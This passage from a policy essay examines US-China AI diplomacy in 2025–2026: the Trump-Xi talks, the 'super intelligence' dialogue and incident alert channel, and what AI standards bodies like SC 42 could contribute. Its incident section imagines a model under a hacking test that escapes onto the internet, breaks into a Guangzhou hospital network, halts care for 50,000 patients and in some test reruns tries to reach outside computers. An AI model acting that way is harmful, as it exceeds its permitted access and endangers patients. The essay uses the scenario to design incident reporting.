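In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel lapsed when the Trump administration took office. Asia Society's July 2026 analysis, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, attributes this to the choice of diplomats and security generalists, who had neither the technical capacity to assess frontier models nor authority over them. MacCarthy and Schonander had described the American delegates as technical experts. The accounts are largely compatible, since the American delegation's two leaders held technology posts but neither ran an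 agency that tests models.

Trump and Xi agreed to open a new dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced it on 19 May, while the White House made no formal announcement at first. Trump told Fox News that guardrails were "a little hard" to agree on between competitors. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was keener, telling CNBC that the two countries would discuss best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors.

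Bessent expected meetings within four to eight weeks, but in late July the governments still had not set a date and China had not chosen its delegates. Quartz (2026) reported that China wanted technical engagement rather than political talks. According to the news site Domino Theory, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in early September that he had met China's science minister at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, where both countries signed principles on emerging technologies. Later that month, negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

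Just before Xi's visit to Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, adding, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Justice Department]!" (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). Within two days the White House announced a standing dialogue and the alert channel in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify an alert or what each side would tell the other.

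On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This topic is closer to SC 42's work than anything else the two governments have said they will discuss.

Five days later BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop buyers from evading American chip controls by renting computing power in third countries. The rule also requires licences for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Bessent's department was therefore preparing to cooperate with China on AI safety while drafting new limits on China's access to chips.

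Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In public, Trump opposed global AI regulation as a threat to innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). Trump nevertheless told NBC that both leaders favoured minimum guardrails but had not discussed what the minimum was (BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*).

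The next day Bessent announced a more specific result, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That is much wider than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, though the account is Bessent's. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The September agreement also promised a session of the new dialogue in November, but it is not clear whether officials held one or counted the presidents' own meeting as that session.

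### Who moved first

Functionalism predicts that technical cooperation will come first and lead to political cooperation. At first glance, events seem to have followed that order.

| Period | Official contact on AI | Standards meetings |
|---|---|---|
| April–May 2024 | Talks in Geneva | SC 42 in Seoul |
| October–November 2024 | Statement on nuclear weapons in Lima | SC 42 in Versailles |
| November 2025 | No dialogue | JTC 1 in Chengdu |
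| April–May 2026 | Presidents agree in Beijing to open a dialogue | SC 42 in Singapore, JTC 1 in São Paulo |

American and Chinese delegations attended the meetings in Chengdu, Singapore and São Paulo, so contact on standards continued after the official dialogue stopped. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls the long gap in official talks "remarkable" given how fast the technology was moving. But this sequence of events does not show that engineers persuaded the presidents to resume talks.

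Bessent gave a different reason in May. He said Anthropic's Mythos model had brought a sudden jump in ability, and he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google within months. He worried that non-state actors would get such models. A government could reach that conclusion from its own companies' test results without taking part in SC 42.

The dialogue also reached the presidents through trade. Asia Society traces it to the trade negotiations Bessent leads. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, this was convenient because several rounds of trade consultations had given the negotiators a channel that met often and worked fairly reliably. A neofunctionalist could call this spillover, since regular contact on tariffs made it easier to start talking about AI. But tariffs were already a matter for presidents, so the case is poor evidence that low politics can lead to high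 politics.

Neither government's September announcements mentioned SC 42, ISO, NIST or any standard in connection with the dialogue. Press reports on the talks name ministers and presidential advisers but no standards experts. American officials may still have consulted NIST in private.

NIST's best route into the talks is CAISI, its centre for testing AI models. Asia Society considers CAISI indispensable for any serious discussion of frontier models because it has more expertise in evaluating them than any other part of the US government. But CAISI cannot license a model or delay its release. Asia Society also found that American officials, including CAISI's, had not engaged seriously with Chinese AI safety experts, even when both attended the same international meetings.

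On the Chinese side, Asia Society points to a safety framework from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, as a natural reference document for the talks. The framework's second version, from September 2025, grades risks and covers loss of control as well as the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But TC260 is not the committee that mirrors SC 42, so Chinese negotiators could draw only on standards work that Americans had not helped to write.

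China's industry ministry is one possible link between SC 42 and the diplomats. It supported the delegation in Geneva, and the institute that runs China's SC 42 mirror committee belongs to it. The institute's staff could have told the negotiators what Americans had accepted in committee, though no public evidence shows that they did.

Researchers seem to have done more than standards experts to prepare for the leaders' dialogue. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, two prominent Chinese computer scientists, signed joint statements on AI "red lines" with Western colleagues. Asia Society expects people like them to be the most likely source of the working-level expertise and trust that a government channel needs. Functionalist theory may be better at explaining whether the dialogue lasts than how it began.

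### "Super intelligence"

The White House said in September that the two countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or "SI". Trump dislikes the usual name because "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). He has said all American government documents will use the new name.

China does not seem to have adopted the term "SI". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments on the same agreement. The White House wrote of an "SI Dialogue" and a channel for warning each other about "SI incidents", while the Chinese government's English text has "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". Perhaps Xi agreed only that the Americans could use their own term.

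A change of name would matter little if both sides had defined the new name the same way. Both countries already use versions of the ISO/IEC 22989 definition of an AI system, but neither government cited it. Without a definition, "super intelligence" is misleading because researchers have long used the term for a system far more capable than any human, but the White House uses it for AI in general.

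The difference affects which military systems the presidents' agreement covers. Bessent said that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". If SI means any AI system in the ISO/IEC sense, the agreement could apply to an air defence system that selects targets by rules engineers wrote decades ago. If SI means only systems more capable than people, the agreement would exclude that system and most of the AI that armed forces use. Chinese and American commanders could each follow the agreement as they understood it and still accuse the other side of breaking it.

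The phrase "humans should always be involved" has a similar gap. An officer with five seconds to approve a strike is involved but has little real control. SC 42's draft guidance on human oversight deals with this problem for civilian systems, but the governments would have to decide for themselves how much time and information a commander needs.

The rules for the alert channel could easily solve the naming problem by stating that "SI" and "AI" both refer to an AI system as ISO/IEC 22989 defines it. Trump and China could each keep their own term without revealing a secret or making a concession. American delegates could still use "artificial intelligence" in SC 42, because ANSI is a private body and the White House does not dictate its vocabulary.

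### One incident, one alert

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body modelled partly on the agreement under which the two countries' militaries discuss safety at sea. The first of its four tasks would be to develop shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents. It would also share information routinely, set up notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. They argue from precedent that Washington and Beijing can sustain such contact if they meet regularly, keep the scope narrow, and both find it useful.

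Definitions come first for a practical reason. Suppose an American company is testing how well a new model can hack. Someone connects the test network to the internet by mistake, and the model breaks into the computers of a hospital group in Guangzhou. For six hours, 50,000 patients cannot get treatment. Chinese engineers trace the intrusion to servers in the United States. American officials, who have just learned the cause from the company, want to tell the Chinese government what happened before anyone there concludes that it was a deliberate attack.

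The obvious phrase for the alert, "loss of control", could make matters worse. An engineer in Guangzhou who knew the term from TS 8200 could think that the model was still inside the hospital network and that nobody could stop it, when it might have stopped at once if anyone had told it to. A reporting standard could avoid the phrase and require reports to state whether anyone ordered the intrusion, whether the system is still running, and whether it obeys a command to stop.

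The alert also needs a severity level that means the same in both capitals. Suppose experts measured disruption by multiplying the number of people affected by the hours the disruption lasted:

hospital intrusion = 50,000 × 6 = 300,000 person-hours

A ten-minute failure of a mobile network with two million users would score slightly higher:

network failure = 2,000,000 × 1/6 ≈ 333,000 person-hours

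Few doctors would accept that ranking. The experts might therefore count each hour without hospital care five times, which would raise the first score to 1.5 million. A committee could agree on a formula like this and check that laboratories in both countries get the same score from the same facts.

It could not set the score at which a government must report an event. Washington would have to report both events if the threshold were 250,000, but only the hospital intrusion if it were 500,000. A low threshold would overload the channel with reports and force each government to reveal more of its weaknesses, while a high one would leave dangerous surprises unreported. Only governments can make that tradeoff, because they will bear the consequences.

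Beijing would also want evidence that the intrusion was an accident. A standard could specify what the company has to record, including the model's version, its instructions, the tools it could use and a timestamped log of its actions, and how to repeat the failure safely. If the company ran the same test 50 times on a closed network and the model tried to reach outside computers in six runs, that would support the American account. It would not rule out the possibility that someone had opened the internet connection on purpose.

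The full logs might show Chinese experts how to hack hospitals. American officials would have to weigh that risk against the risk of not being believed. They could not quote an official test score instead. Under an executive order of June 2026, security agencies are developing a classified benchmark for models' cyber abilities, because a public threshold could reveal sensitive information about cyber operations. The company might not be free to send its own evidence either, because the 2024 export exemption covers standards work but probably not the investigation of a real incident.

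| Part of the alert | What a standards body could supply | What governments must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Type of incident | Definitions and a list of questions | Whether military and intelligence systems are included |
| Severity | A scale and a way to calculate it | The level that requires an alert, and how quickly |
| Evidence | A log format and a method for repeating the failure | What to release, and whether to believe the other side |
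| Response | A format for follow-up reports | Whether to treat the event as an attack |

Most of the items in the middle column do not yet exist as international standards, though the OECD's proposed reporting format would be a good place to start. SC 42 is also slow for this purpose. If it began a full project in January 2027, the standard would be due in January 2030, a year after Trump's term ends. The two governments would need a working list of definitions long before then.

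They could write a short list themselves, test it in a joint exercise and then send the unclassified part to SC 42. Godek and Elmgren want technical officials and industry representatives in the subgroups of their proposed dialogue, and people with SC 42 experience could fill some of those places. The Cold War group of seismologists is a useful precedent because governments still decided what to do with its findings.

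### Too much attention or too little

Engineers may find it harder to write a standard that presidents care about. In October The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported that officials were considering cooperation on AI as a "deliverable" for Shenzhen. If a joint standard became one, delegates might come to SC 42 with orders about its wording, much as some did at the colour television talks of 1965.

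The link with trade adds to the danger. According to the Fudan analysis, the AI dialogue is likely to lean towards trade issues such as export controls. Chinese negotiators could then hold back support for a testing standard in the hope of getting better chips, or American negotiators could support a Chinese draft in return for farm purchases. In either bargain, support would not depend on whether the test works. Trump's opposition to global regulation could also make American delegates wary of any text with a safety threshold, even a voluntary one.

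So far these are possibilities. The public record shows no such instructions to SC 42 delegates. A bargain between the two governments would also still need votes from dozens of other national bodies.

There is more evidence that the leaders will ignore standards work. They have discussed military decisions, serious incidents and pre-release testing for months without mentioning a standards body. CAISI and a Chinese laboratory could compare test methods directly, much faster than through SC 42, and the most sensitive American tests are classified anyway.

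CAISI would be the natural body to connect the two kinds of work, but it has had a difficult year. In April the White House removed its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the administration. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations while the government carried out the executive order. Asia Society describes a wider "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who understand frontier models are not the people with power over them, and finds the same gap in China. SC 42 cannot close this gap because its experts have no authority over frontier models.

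Standards bodies have an advantage over the dialogue because their published work outlasts the officials who asked for it. The Geneva channel ended with the Biden administration and left no joint text on testing or reporting. If the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects produces something both governments will publish, SC 42 could preserve it and open it to criticism from its 47 other P-members. That would expose the text to some political pressure, but a private understanding between Bessent and his Chinese counterparts might not survive either side's next change of personnel.

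The incident form would be a better first choice than a test of hacking ability, because experts can agree on its questions in public and neither government has to reveal anything until it has an incident to report.
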